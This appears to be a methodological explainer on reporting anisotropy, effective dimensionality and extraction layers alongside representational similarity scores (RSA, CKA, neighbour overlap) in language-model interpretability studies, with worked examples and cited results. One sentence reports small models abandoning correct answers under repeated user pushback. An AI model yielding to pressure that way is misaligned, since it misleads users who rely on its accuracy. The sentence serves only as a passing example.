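# When to report anisotropy and extraction-layer diagnostics alongside similarity results in interpretability studies

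## What a cross-model similarity score compares, and what anisotropy is

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Some of this research compares networks, for instance to find out whether two language models from different companies arrange the same concepts in the same way internally. Such studies usually summarize the comparison as one number per pair of models. On most scales, a score near 1 means the two models arrange the concepts similarly, and a score near 0 means their arrangements have little in common.

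Suppose a study compares how two models represent emotions and gets a similarity score of 0.20. The models may organise emotions differently, or they may organise them in much the same way and the measurement on one of them failed. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell which. This problem came up in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), where one small model scored about 0.2 against every other model in the study. The paper recommends reporting each model's anisotropy beside each similarity score. Anisotropy is roughly the degree to which a model's internal vectors all point the same way.

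### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer and token position, the model computes a list of numbers called an activation. The architecture fixes the length of this list, which is called the model's width. The width is 1,152 in Google's Gemma-3 1B and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

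Most of these comparisons use activations from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A researcher has to pick a depth at which to read the stream, called the extraction layer.

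The usual way to compare two activations from the same model is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors do not affect it.

The dot product doesn't work for comparing vectors from two different models. It is undefined if the vectors have different widths, such as 1,152 and 4,096. Equal width doesn't help much either. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have a width of 4,096, but the 17th number in one has no particular connection with the 17th number in the other. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream having no "privileged basis". Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to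 it, would change the numbers without changing the model's behavior.

### Comparing tables instead of vectors

Neuroscientists met the same obstacle earlier, since nobody knows which neuron in one brain corresponds to which neuron in another, or to which unit of a computer model. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed a way around it, the method of the same name (RSA). *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) lays out the steps. The researcher records a pattern of activity for each item in one system, then calculates how dissimilar each pair of patterns is and enters the results in a table called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The researcher then does the same for the second system and correlates the two tables. This doesn't require matching units in one system with units in the other.

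The final step uses Spearman correlation, which compares only how the two models rank the pairs of emotions. In a made-up example with three emotions, model A has a cosine of 0.8 between "happy" and "grateful", −0.4 between "grateful" and "sad", and −0.6 between "happy" and "sad". In model B the same three cosines are 0.5, −0.1 and −0.3. The values differ, but both models rank the pairs in the same order, so the correlation is 1. With 21 emotions there are 210 pairs to rank. The result is the same whether the tables hold cosines or distances (one minus the cosine), as long as both tables hold the same measure.

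Two other families of measure recur in this literature. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, also compares relations between inputs within each model, but it uses dot products, so the lengths of the vectors count as well as their angles. Let X and Y be the two models' activations for the same inputs, one input per row, with the average of every column already subtracted. Linear CKA is then

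CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a model's activations or scaling them all by one factor leaves it unchanged.

Neighbourhood measures keep less information. For each item, they compute the fraction of its k nearest neighbours that the two models share, then average over all items. If the three nearest neighbours of "happy" are "grateful", "hopeful" and "proud" in one model and "grateful", "hopeful" and "loving" in the other, that item scores two thirds. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) defines all these measures and warns that a raw score from any of them cannot be interpreted without a baseline.

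These scores do not measure behaviour. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish representational similarity, which concerns activations, from functional similarity, which concerns outputs. They note that two models can produce similar outputs from dissimilar representations. They also caution that a high representational score does not necessarily mean the models are alike overall, because each measure ignores certain differences by design.

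### The shared offset

RSA, CKA and neighbourhood measures all start from relations between activations within a single model. Anisotropy is the tendency of those activations to point in nearly the same direction whatever the input.

The simplest source of anisotropy is a shared offset. For example, in a model with three numbers per activation, every activation might contain the offset (10, 0, 0). If one input adds (0, 1, 0) and another adds (0, −1, 0), the activations are (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0). Their dot product is 100 − 1 = 99 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. The offset makes the activations nearly identical by cosine, even though the parts specific to each input point in opposite directions.

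Centring means subtracting the average activation. Here the average is (10, 0, 0), which leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and the cosine between those is −1. This particular answer is a little too easy, because any two different vectors end up opposed once one subtracts their own average. Adding two more inputs, with activations (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1), makes the example fairer and leaves the average where it was:

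| Pair of inputs | Raw cosine, offset 10 | Raw cosine, offset 100 | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed deviations | 0.980 | 0.9998 | −1 |
| Perpendicular deviations | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 0 |

The offset reduces a difference of 1 to 0.01, and a larger offset reduces it further. The pairs keep their order in this simple example, but detecting that order requires measuring the cosines very precisely.

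With an offset of 10, the average raw cosine over all six pairs is 0.987. When the inputs are unrelated, this average is called the mean random cosine, and it is the most common measure of anisotropy. A value of 0 means the activations have no preferred direction, and a value near 1 means they all lie in a narrow cone.

### Where the measure came from

The mean random cosine goes back to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which studied how much a word's vector changes with the sentence around it within each of three language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Ethayarajh measured this by the average cosine between vectors for the same word in different sentences. An average of 0.95 looks like weak dependence on context, but it indicates strong dependence if two random words in the same layer have an average cosine of 0.99, because the same word in two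 sentences is then less alike than two random words.

Ethayarajh corrected for this by estimating the average cosine between random words separately for each layer, from 1,000 randomly sampled word representations, and subtracting that baseline. In the example, the adjusted value is 0.95 − 0.99 = −0.04. In GPT-2, the baseline was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12, the last layer.

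Centring subtracts a vector from the activations before the cosines are computed, while baseline subtraction takes a single number away from the cosines themselves. In the four-input example with an offset of 10, subtracting a baseline of 0.987 changes the raw cosines from 0.980 and 0.990 to −0.007 and 0.003. The values are now close to zero, but the gap between them is still only 0.010.

Recent studies still find high baselines. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measured random cosines above 0.90 in several models of Alibaba's Qwen family and subtracted a baseline for each model and layer before making comparisons. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports mean random cosines from 0.86 to 0.99 across six representative multilingual models.

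Researchers disagree about what causes anisotropy. Holmström and colleagues cite 2021 work by Biś and co-authors, who argued that much of the effect is a common shift like the offset above, and that activations look far more evenly spread once the mean is subtracted. Other papers attribute it to the attention mechanism or to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Researchers also disagree about how to measure it. Holmström and colleagues also use "anisotropy" for activations whose variance lies in only a few directions, which a mean random cosine need not reveal. They measure this by counting the principal components (the directions of greatest variation, in order) needed to keep 98% of the variance, a figure known as effective dimensionality.

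### Errors in both directions

A shared offset can make vectors for unrelated things look alike. In an extreme case, *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared the final states of a Mamba model, which carries a running state through the text instead of using a transformer's attention, after it read ten sentences on unconnected subjects such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza. The average cosine was 0.9999. In the first eight numbers of the state, a sentence about a cat on a mat and one about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place. When the study instead averaged the model's outputs over all tokens, the mean cosine for the same sentences was 0.453. The near-identity was therefore specific to the final states and did not extend to every vector from the model.

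Noise has the opposite effect and makes similar things look different. A measurement's reliability is how closely its results agree when it is repeated on fresh data of the same kind. If two tables contain independent errors, the expected correlation between them is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. (This rule is for Pearson correlation, so it is only a rough guide for rank correlations.) Suppose two models' emotion tables truly correlate at 0.85, but one table has a reliability of 0.9 and the other only 0.06. The expected score is then 0.85 × √(0.9 × 0.06), or about 0.20, so two models that largely agree can produce the puzzling score from the start of this section.

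Anisotropy can contribute to this second kind of error through rounding. Many studies run models in 16-bit arithmetic, where representable numbers just below 1,000 are half a unit apart. If a large shared offset puts a coordinate of the activation near 1,000, differences between inputs much smaller than half a unit are rounded to either zero or half a unit. Centring the activations afterwards removes the offset but does not recover the original differences.

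### Twelve small models and 21 emotions

Jeong's study contains both high scores and a suspicious low one. It covers twelve open models from six families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each family has a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruct model, trained further to follow instructions. The study counts the two Llama generations as separate families.

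For each of 21 emotion labels, including "afraid", "grateful", "brooding" and "neutral", Jeong gave the model short third-person passages that evoke the emotion by description, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. Jeong averaged over passages to get one vector per emotion, subtracted the mean of all 21 vectors from each, and kept the layer where the resulting vectors were most spread out. The cosines between all 210 pairs of emotions make up the model's table, and the similarity score for two models is the Spearman correlation between their tables.

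The anisotropy figure is the average cosine similarity, at the same layer, between activations for twenty neutral sentences such as "Today is Tuesday." Jeong computed it without removing the activations' shared offset, whereas the emotion vectors had already been centered by subtracting their common mean.

| Family | Parameters | Width | Anisotropy, base | Anisotropy, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
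| Gemma-3 | 1B | 1,152 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | 1,536 | 0.830 | 0.848 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7B | 2,048 | 0.854 | 0.808 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 3,072 | 0.649 | 0.627 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7B | 4,096 | 0.532 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 4,096 | 0.642 | 0.680 |

The instruct models of the five families other than Gemma have closely matching emotion tables. Their ten pairwise scores range from 0.74 (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) to 0.92 (the two Llamas), with a mean of 0.83. The tables can be similar even when the models behave very differently. Under repeated pushback from a user, the Qwen model abandoned a correct answer in 80% of test scenarios and the Llama 3.2 model in 20%, yet their emotion tables correlate at 0.81.

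Gemma-3 1B does not fit the pattern. Its instruct version scores between 0.53 and 0.63 against the other five instruct models. Its base version scores between 0.17 and 0.25 against all eleven other models, including 0.19 against its own instruct version. Jeong reads the uniformly low scores as a sign that noise dominates the base model's table, and argues that treating them as a finding about how Gemma represents emotions would be a measurement error. Jeong also acknowledges that this model becomes numerically unstable in 16-bit arithmetic from about layer 12 onward. The emotion vectors come from layer 9, before the instability begins, but Jeong could not fully separate a real property of the model from an effect of numerical precision.

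Jeong therefore recommends that studies of this kind report the raw cosine-based similarity together with each model's anisotropy at the extraction layer, and that readers treat a score as unreliable when either model's anisotropy exceeds about 0.95. For example, the similarity of 0.19 between the two versions of Gemma-3 1B would be reported with their anisotropies of 0.997 and 0.982.

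## Deciding when anisotropy needs to be reported: how each similarity measure responds to it

Jeong's recommendation covers studies in which RSA correlates two tables of cosines. Some other measures give exactly the same score however large the shared offset is. A workable rule is to report anisotropy whenever a shared offset, or a few directions with very high variance, could change the score. The rule also has to cover the steps before the measure, because an earlier step can distort the vectors even if the measure itself is unaffected by an offset.

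### What leaves each score unchanged

A measure is invariant to a change in the activations if that change never alters its score. Klabunde and colleagues tabulate the invariances of more than thirty measures. The relevant one for an offset is invariance to translation, which means adding the same vector to every activation. Translation preserves the straight-line distance between any two activations but can change the angle between them, so an offset has no effect on measures built on distances but can change those built on cosines. For RSA and nearest neighbours, the effect depends on whether the researcher compares items by distance or by cosine. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that centring the activations first gives a measure translation invariance that it would otherwise lack.

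The offset in the earlier four-input example squeezed the cosines together but left the pairs in the same order. An offset can also change the order. Suppose the offset is (10, 0, 0) and three inputs have activations equal to the offset plus a = (0, 1, 0), b = (0, 3, 0) and c = (0, 0.5, 0.5). Three more inputs have activations equal to the offset plus −a, −b and −c, so the average activation is the offset. After centring, the cosine is 1 for a and b and 0.71 for a and c. With the offset left in, the cosine is 0.982 for a and b and 0.998 for a and c, so the nearest neighbour of a changes from b to c. This happens because cosine mostly reflects the distance between two activations when the offset is large, and a is closer to c than to b.

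| Measure | What never changes the score | Effect of a shared offset | Effect of a few high-variance directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between raw activations | Rotation, vector length | Changes it | Changes it |
| RSA on cosines of uncentred vectors | Rotation, vector length, linear rescaling of either table | Can change it | Changes it |
| RSA on cosines of centred vectors | Rotation, overall scale, offset, linear rescaling of either table | None, apart from rounding | Changes it |
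| Linear CKA | Rotation, overall scale, offset | None, apart from rounding | Changes it strongly |
| Per-neuron correlation | Offset, scale of each neuron | None, apart from rounding | Can change it, if the directions spread over many neurons |
| Nearest neighbours by cosine, uncentred | Rotation, vector length, anything that leaves the neighbours the same | Can change it | Can change it |
| Any measure applied after PCA | Everything in the discarded components | None, if the PCA centres first and the measure uses the centred scores | Determines what the measure receives |

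Raw cosine similarity is the clearest case for reporting anisotropy. *The False Resonance* (2026) examined the cosine between two recordings' vectors in the model emotion2vec, which speech researchers use to judge whether the recordings express the same emotion. For 1,000 random pairs of recordings in each of six datasets, the raw scores consistently fell between 0.92 and 0.98, so a score of 0.95 in these datasets does not indicate that two recordings express the same emotion.

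The effect is more severe when the offset is large relative to the differences between inputs. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the activations of each token type in two models and measured how far these averages lay from their common centre. The typical distance was about 0.8 times the length of the offset in GPT-2's early and middle layers, 0.3 times at its last layer, and 0.6 to 0.7 times in the deeper layers of Google's Gemma-2. If the deviations have similar lengths and are perpendicular to each other and to the offset, the cosine is 1/(1 + r²), where r is the ratio of the deviations' length to the offset's. This gives 0.61 for a ratio of 0.8 and 0.92 for a ratio of 0.3. By the same formula, the cosine of 0.997 for Gemma-3 1B base corresponds to deviations about one eighteenth as long as the offset.

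Jeong's similarity scores, however, belong in the third row of the table because they come from centred emotion vectors. Centring removes any offset common to all the emotion passages, apart from rounding, so such an offset cannot by itself explain why Gemma-3 1B base scores about 0.2. The 0.997 is at most a symptom of some other problem.

A few directions may dominate the centred vectors. The cosines in this model's emotion table have a standard deviation of 0.333, against 0.165 for the instruct version and less than 0.13 for the base models of the other five families. Vectors confined to a few directions tend to have cosines far from zero. For random directions in D dimensions, the standard deviation is about 1/√D, so 0.333 would correspond to about nine dimensions. Real structure among the emotions also widens the spread, so this is only a hint. A count of principal components would be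 a better test, but the study's four geometric descriptors do not include one.

A dominant direction can strongly affect CKA even after centring. Suppose two models each have zero-mean activations with ten uncorrelated directions of variation, and the models agree on only one of them. If all ten have the same variance, linear CKA is 0.1. If the shared direction has ten times the standard deviation of the others, CKA rises to 0.999. If the models instead agree on the nine small directions and differ on the large one, CKA is 0.001.

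### A comparison of four measures on 21 models

Holmström and colleagues tested how much these differences matter in practice. They compared languages within one model instead of comparing models, but the calculations are of the same kind. The study covers 21 base models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, from the BLOOM, OPT, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families. For each model, the researchers measured how far ten languages share representations, using 1,012 sentences translated into all ten. They used four measures:

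- CKA between the sentence vectors of each pair of languages.
- Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC). For each neuron, this is the absolute correlation between its values on sentences in one language and on their translations in another, averaged over neurons.
- GMM dominance, named after the Gaussian mixture model. The procedure reduces token activations by PCA, fits one bell-shaped distribution per language, and counts the tokens that are more probable under another language's distribution than under their own.
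- Interlingual local overlap (ILO). This finds each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine. It combines the share of tokens with at least three other languages among their neighbours and the share of other languages that turn up as neighbours at all.

The researchers then trained each model further on English examples and tested it in up to nine other languages. The five tasks were reading comprehension, logical inference, commonsense reasoning, topic classification and question answering. A model's transfer score is its average result in the other languages. If a measure captures real sharing between languages, models that score high on it should transfer well.

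| Measure | Correlation with transfer | With model size held fixed | Tasks with a significant correlation | p-value within families | Correlation without OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 | 0.78 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 | 0.66 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The within-family test shuffles the transfer scores only among models of the same family. It checks whether a measure tracks transfer within a family, such as among the five BLOOM models, or only separates families that transfer well from those that transfer poorly. Only ILO passes. ANC's high correlation comes from differences between families, and it drops when the researchers leave out OPT, whose training data was mostly English.

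The ranking is somewhat uncertain because models in one family share data and design, so the researchers put the effective sample for comparisons between families closer to five than to 21. The gap between 0.014 and 0.056 on the within-family test is also narrow. An analysis in the paper's appendix conflicts with its conclusion that CKA shows no association with transfer at any level. Within a single model, the CKA between a language and English tends to be higher for languages that transfer better. This correlation is positive in 18 of the 21 models, with a median of 0.47, compared with 0.68 for ILO and 0.77 for ANC measured against English.

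### How a PCA step removed the languages

GMM dominance failed on XGLM-4.5B. It scored the model at 0.03, the same as the mostly English OPT-6.7B, although XGLM's transfer score (0.55) is much closer to BLOOM-7.1B's (0.60) than to OPT's (0.41). ILO, by contrast, was 0.44 for XGLM, 0.40 for BLOOM and 0.15 for OPT.

The cause is the PCA step, which keeps the fewest components that together hold 98% of the variance. In every model with high GMM dominance, it kept two components at the layer where the measure peaked, though the models' widths ranged from 1,024 to 5,120. The procedure always keeps at least two, so one might have been enough to reach 98%. In the models with low dominance, it kept at least 20. Lowering the threshold to 90% did not remove the split between the models with high and low dominance.

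Holmström and colleagues then tested whether the components that PCA had discarded held information about language. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a text's language from its activation. On the full activations, the probes were at least 96% accurate at every layer of every model. At the layers with high GMM dominance, they were 96 to 99% accurate on the discarded components but only about 10% accurate on the retained ones, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten languages. A high score therefore meant that the procedure could not tell the languages apart in a plane that held almost no information about language, even though the models still distinguished them in the remaining dimensions.

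The mean random cosine doesn't show how many principal components a model needs. It is 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but OPT needs 3,477 components to keep 98% of the variance, and Qwen3 needs two. A study that applies PCA before its similarity measure should therefore report the number of components kept. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 have the strongest transfer of the five families and are also among the most anisotropic, so high anisotropy doesn't necessarily mean a model is bad.

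### Which measures the offset changed

ILO uses cosines of uncentred activations, so an offset could have distorted it. Holmström and colleagues checked for this by subtracting each layer's mean activation over all tokens and languages and recomputing ILO. The peak score changed by 0.003 on average and by at most 0.010.

The effect of centring depends on the input. A second version of ILO uses one averaged vector per sentence instead of individual tokens. Centring changed its peak by 0.043 on average and by up to 0.127, with the largest changes in the most anisotropic models. This is probably because averaging over a sentence cancels much of what is specific to each token but keeps the offset. Even so, the sentence version correlated with transfer at 0.93, slightly above the token version, so an offset can change the scores noticeably without disrupting the order of the models.

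The paper's explanation for CKA's weak results is less convincing. It says that CKA "is inflated by the shared cone direction", meaning the offset, and contrasts this with ANC, which subtracts each neuron's mean. But according to the appendix, the researchers centred every column before computing CKA, as Kornblith and colleagues assume in their definition. The researchers centred each language separately, which removes even an offset specific to French or Turkish. Adding a constant vector to all the activations would therefore not have changed the CKA scores.

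CKA stays between 0.58 and 0.73 across all 21 models, and something else must explain this. The extra weight that CKA gives to high-variance directions is a more plausible reason than averaging over layers, which is ruled out because taking each model's peak layer instead gives a correlation with transfer of 0.12. ANC standardises each neuron, so all neurons count equally. CKA's chance level also rises when the activations have many dimensions and the inputs are few, which could compress the range too. For a study that uses standard CKA, the number of principal components is a more relevant diagnostic than the mean random cosine.

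### Rescaling the table cannot help

Correcting for anisotropy looks simpler than reporting it. Jeong first tried to adjust each model's table of cosines with the formula

RDM′ = (RDM − (1 − anisotropy)) / std(RDM)

where std is the standard deviation of the entries. The similarity scores did not change, and Jeong then realised that they could not. The formula subtracts one number from every entry and divides by another, and no operation of that kind affects a correlation.

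A small case shows why. Take the cosines for four pairs of emotions in two models, and rescale the second model's values by subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.2:

| Pair | Model P | Model Q | Model Q, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

Rescaling leaves the order of the pairs in model Q unchanged (2, 1, 4, 3 from highest to lowest), so the Spearman correlation with model P stays at 0.6.

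Pearson correlation uses the values themselves. It divides the sum of the products of the two models' deviations from their means by the square root of the product of their sums of squared deviations. Before rescaling, this is 0.24 / √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.6, and afterwards it is 1.2 / √(0.8 × 5) = 0.6. Subtracting 0.1 shifts the mean by the same amount, so the deviations don't change. Dividing by 0.2 makes both the numerator and the denominator five times larger, so their ratio doesn't change. The correlation stays the same for any subtracted number and any positive divisor, even if the other table is rescaled with a different pair of numbers.

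Subtracting a random-pair baseline from each cosine, as Ethayarajh did, is an operation of this kind. It helps when the result is an average cosine, but it has no effect on RSA. Multiplying a model's activations by a constant changes neither RSA nor CKA. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the constant drops out when CKA normalises its score and when RSA ranks the entries.

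Jeong suggests that a non-linear change to the entries could alter the score. For Spearman correlation, the change must also reorder the entries, because the score depends only on their ranks. Cubing the entries, for example, leaves their ranks unchanged. The usual way to reorder them is to alter the vectors before computing the cosines.

### Correcting the vectors

Centring is the simplest such correction, and the main decision is which activations to average. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, asked whether models trained on code place one programming language at the centre of the others. The mean cosine for random pairs was at least 0.74 at every layer of their three models, so they centred the activations first. They subtracted the mean of all code samples when comparing programming languages with each other, and the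 mean of the code and the English descriptions together when comparing them with English. Subtracting a separate mean for each language would have moved every language's average to zero, leaving no differences between the averages to compare.

A centred cosine depends on the pool of vectors used to compute the mean, so the same two recordings or programs can get different scores in different datasets. A study that centres its vectors should state what it averaged.

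Earlier work had identified C# or Go as the most central programming language, but Diera and colleagues found no universal centre once they had applied their controls. Centring alone cannot explain the difference, because they also restricted the comparison to programs of similar length. Length was a serious confound, and centring does not correct for it because it only removes an offset. Before the restriction, the similarity between a programming language and English correlated with the average length of its programs, at up to 0.96 in one model.

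After centring, a few directions may still hold most of the variance. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed removing these too. They worked with older word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector, and *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) applied the method to sentence vectors from transformers. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean μ from every vector v, which gives ṽ = v − μ.
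2. Run PCA on the centred vectors to find the directions of greatest variance, u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1.
3. Subtract the part of each vector that lies along the first D directions: v′ = ṽ − (u₁ · ṽ)u₁ − … − (u_D · ṽ)u_D.

For example, the four centred vectors (6, 1, 0), (6, −1, 0), (−6, 0, 1) and (−6, 0, −1) have by far the most variance in the first coordinate, and the cosine between the first two is 0.95. Setting that coordinate to zero turns those two into (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), which have a cosine of −1.

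Mu and Viswanath suggest setting D to about one hundredth of the vectors' width. They tested the method partly on how well cosines matched human ratings of word similarity. With GloVe vectors, the match improved on six of seven benchmarks, for instance from 28.3 to 32.2 on a set of verbs (where 100 is a perfect match), and fell from 77.0 to 74.4 on the seventh. The gains may be partly because the top directions largely encoded how common a word is, which has little to do with its meaning.

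### When a correction removes the signal

The top directions can carry meaningful information. If the first coordinate in the example separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions, removing it deletes the most important distinction in the data. In the multilingual models, at the layers where PCA left two components, the languages are indistinguishable in those two and almost perfectly distinguishable in the rest. Removing the top two components would make a layer that looks neutral between languages look sharply divided by language.

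With few items, the correction can make the comparison impossible. Jeong's 21 centred emotion vectors span at most 20 dimensions, and the one-hundredth rule would remove about 12 directions from Gemma-3 1B and about 41 from Llama 3.1 8B. If the researcher estimated those directions from the emotion vectors, at most 8 dimensions would remain in Gemma and none in Llama. Whitening, which rescales the components to equal variance, would make every pairwise cosine exactly −0.05 if the 21 vectors span all 20 dimensions, leaving no ranking to correlate.

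The remedy is to estimate the directions from a large, separate set of ordinary text. Mu and Viswanath used the whole vocabulary, and they criticised a rival method for estimating its direction from the dataset under study, because that direction would reflect whatever those texts had in common. Jeong did not try such a correction, so it is still unknown whether Gemma-3 1B base would resemble the other models once its dominant directions were removed.

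The broadest evidence for correcting comes from Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They compared 30 sets of vectors from language, image and combined models on a collection of captioned images. For each pair of sets, they measured the fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours that the two sets shared, first with the raw vectors and then after centring them and scaling each back to length 1. The overlap rose for every pair, though only by hundredths. With samples of 1,000 items, chance overlap is about 0.01 with or without centring, so a change in the chance level can't explain the rise.

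Bangachev and colleagues interpret this as removing a bias specific to each model, and they caution that the mean may be only part of that bias. A higher score does not prove that the measurement is better, because subtracting a real difference between two models would also raise it. Reporting the score with and without the correction is safer. The offset made little difference if the two scores agree, as they did for the token version of ILO. If they differ, the corrected score needs independent support, such as the transfer tests in the multilingual study.

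The remaining option is to change the measure, but this also has limits. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sums of neurons that correlate best between two models. Neither an offset nor the variance of individual directions affects it. But Kornblith and colleagues objected that measures with this much invariance fail when there are more neurons than items. With 21 emotions and at least 1,152 neurons, CCA would show perfect agreement between almost any two models, even unrelated ones. A variant called SVCCA avoids this by running PCA first, usually keeping 99% of the variance, but PCA is the step that made GMM dominance misleading. Jeong also considered measuring the absolute distance between two tables, which rescaling would affect, but decided against it because the study is about which emotions each model places close together, and this distance would also depend on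 how widely each model spreads them.

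## Measuring anisotropy so that readers can compare the figures

An anisotropy figure depends on the model and on which activations the researcher samples. In the study by Diera and colleagues, CodeLlama's mean random cosine ranges from 0.74 to 0.97 depending on the layer. Readers can compare figures from two papers only if both papers state how they obtained them.

### The basic formulas

The calculation is short. The researcher picks a set of texts, runs them through the model and keeps the activations at one layer, either at a chosen token position or averaged over all the tokens of a text. For N random pairs of these activations, the mean random cosine is

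A = (1/N) Σ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two activations in a pair. Sampling pairs is a convenience, since there is an exact shortcut. Scale all n activations to length 1, average them, and call the squared length of that average s. The mean cosine over all pairs of different activations is then (ns − 1)/(n − 1). In the earlier four-input example with an offset of 10, s is 100/101 and the formula gives 0.987, as before.

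Diera and colleagues also report a mean-norm ratio, the length of the average activation divided by the average length of the activations:

R = ‖mean of h‖ / mean of ‖h‖

They call the two measures complementary, but R² is nearly equal to A if the activations all have about the same length. In their own results, the lowest mean cosines for the three models are 0.94, 0.74 and 0.84, close to the squares of the lowest ratios, which are 0.94, 0.72 and 0.85. If a paper already reports one of the measures, adding the other gives readers little new information.

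Effective dimensionality does add something. After centring the activations, PCA gives the variance along each principal component, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, where d is the model's width. The effective dimensionality is the smallest k for which

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) ≥ 0.98

This needs far more data than a mean cosine does, because n centred activations span at most n − 1 dimensions. Jeong's twenty neutral sentences therefore cannot give a figure above 19. Holmström and colleagues used 10,000 tokens from each of ten languages, for models whose activations had at most 5,120 dimensions.

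### What a mean cosine implies about the activations

A mean cosine is easier to interpret as a ratio of lengths. The earlier formula, 1/(1 + r²), converts one into the other. It holds because, with a shared offset m and perpendicular deviations of length |d|, the dot product of two activations is |m|² and the squared length of each is |m|² + |d|², so

A = |m|² / (|m|² + |d|²), and therefore |d| / |m| = √(1/A − 1)

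| Mean random cosine | Length of deviations, as a share of the offset | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.491 | 102% | Mistral 7B instruct |
| 0.848 | 42% | Qwen 2.5 1.5B instruct |
| 0.95 | 23% | Jeong's suggested cut-off |
| 0.982 | 14% | Gemma-3 1B instruct |
| 0.997 | 5.5% | Gemma-3 1B base |

The scale is very compressed near 1. The two Gemma models differ by only 0.015, but relative to the offset, the base model's deviations are less than half as long as the other model's. Two decimals are too few in this range because a printed 0.99 could stand for anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which corresponds to deviations from 12% down to 7% of the offset. Three decimals are enough for most models. The formula cannot be used to determine whether a given value makes a similarity score fail.

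### How the sample changes the figure

Anisotropy should be measured on texts that resemble those in the similarity study. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026) measured nine models on sentences in 30 languages and found that, across most layers, languages with less training data had higher mean cosines. At the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a language's mean cosine correlated at −0.95 with the amount of web text available in that language. An anisotropy figure for English is therefore a poor guide to a study that uses Yorùbá.

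Token position can matter even more. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the mean cosine between tokens that open a text was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 between tokens elsewhere. The sample should exclude opening tokens unless the study uses them.

Averaging over tokens also raises the mean cosine. If single tokens have a mean cosine of 0.60, then |d|²/|m|² is 0.67 by the formula above. Averaging 20 tokens with independent deviations divides the squared deviation by 20 and doesn't change the offset, which gives a mean cosine of 0.97. The tokens of a real text are related, so the actual rise will be smaller, but the same model can still fall above or below 0.95 depending on whether the researcher pools.

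Anisotropy should be measured at the layer the study extracts from. In most of the model families that Holmström and colleagues measured, the mean cosine climbs quickly after the input, stays high through the middle layers and drops sharply in the last two. XGLM-4.5B is one exception, with a mean cosine that dips to 0.57 in the middle of the network.

The number of distinct texts matters more than the number of pairs. Twenty sentences give 190 pairs, but each sentence appears in 19 of them, so one odd sentence affects a tenth of the pairs being averaged. A second set of twenty sentences would test the anisotropy figure better than any amount of resampling from the first.

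Published protocols differ on nearly all of these points:

| Study | Texts | One activation is | Pairs | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong | Twenty short neutral sentences | Probably the last token of a sentence | 190 | The extraction layer |
| Holmström and colleagues | Parallel sentences in ten languages, pooled | One token | 5,000 | All |
| Diera and colleagues | Programs in eleven programming languages | The average over a program | 10,000 | All |
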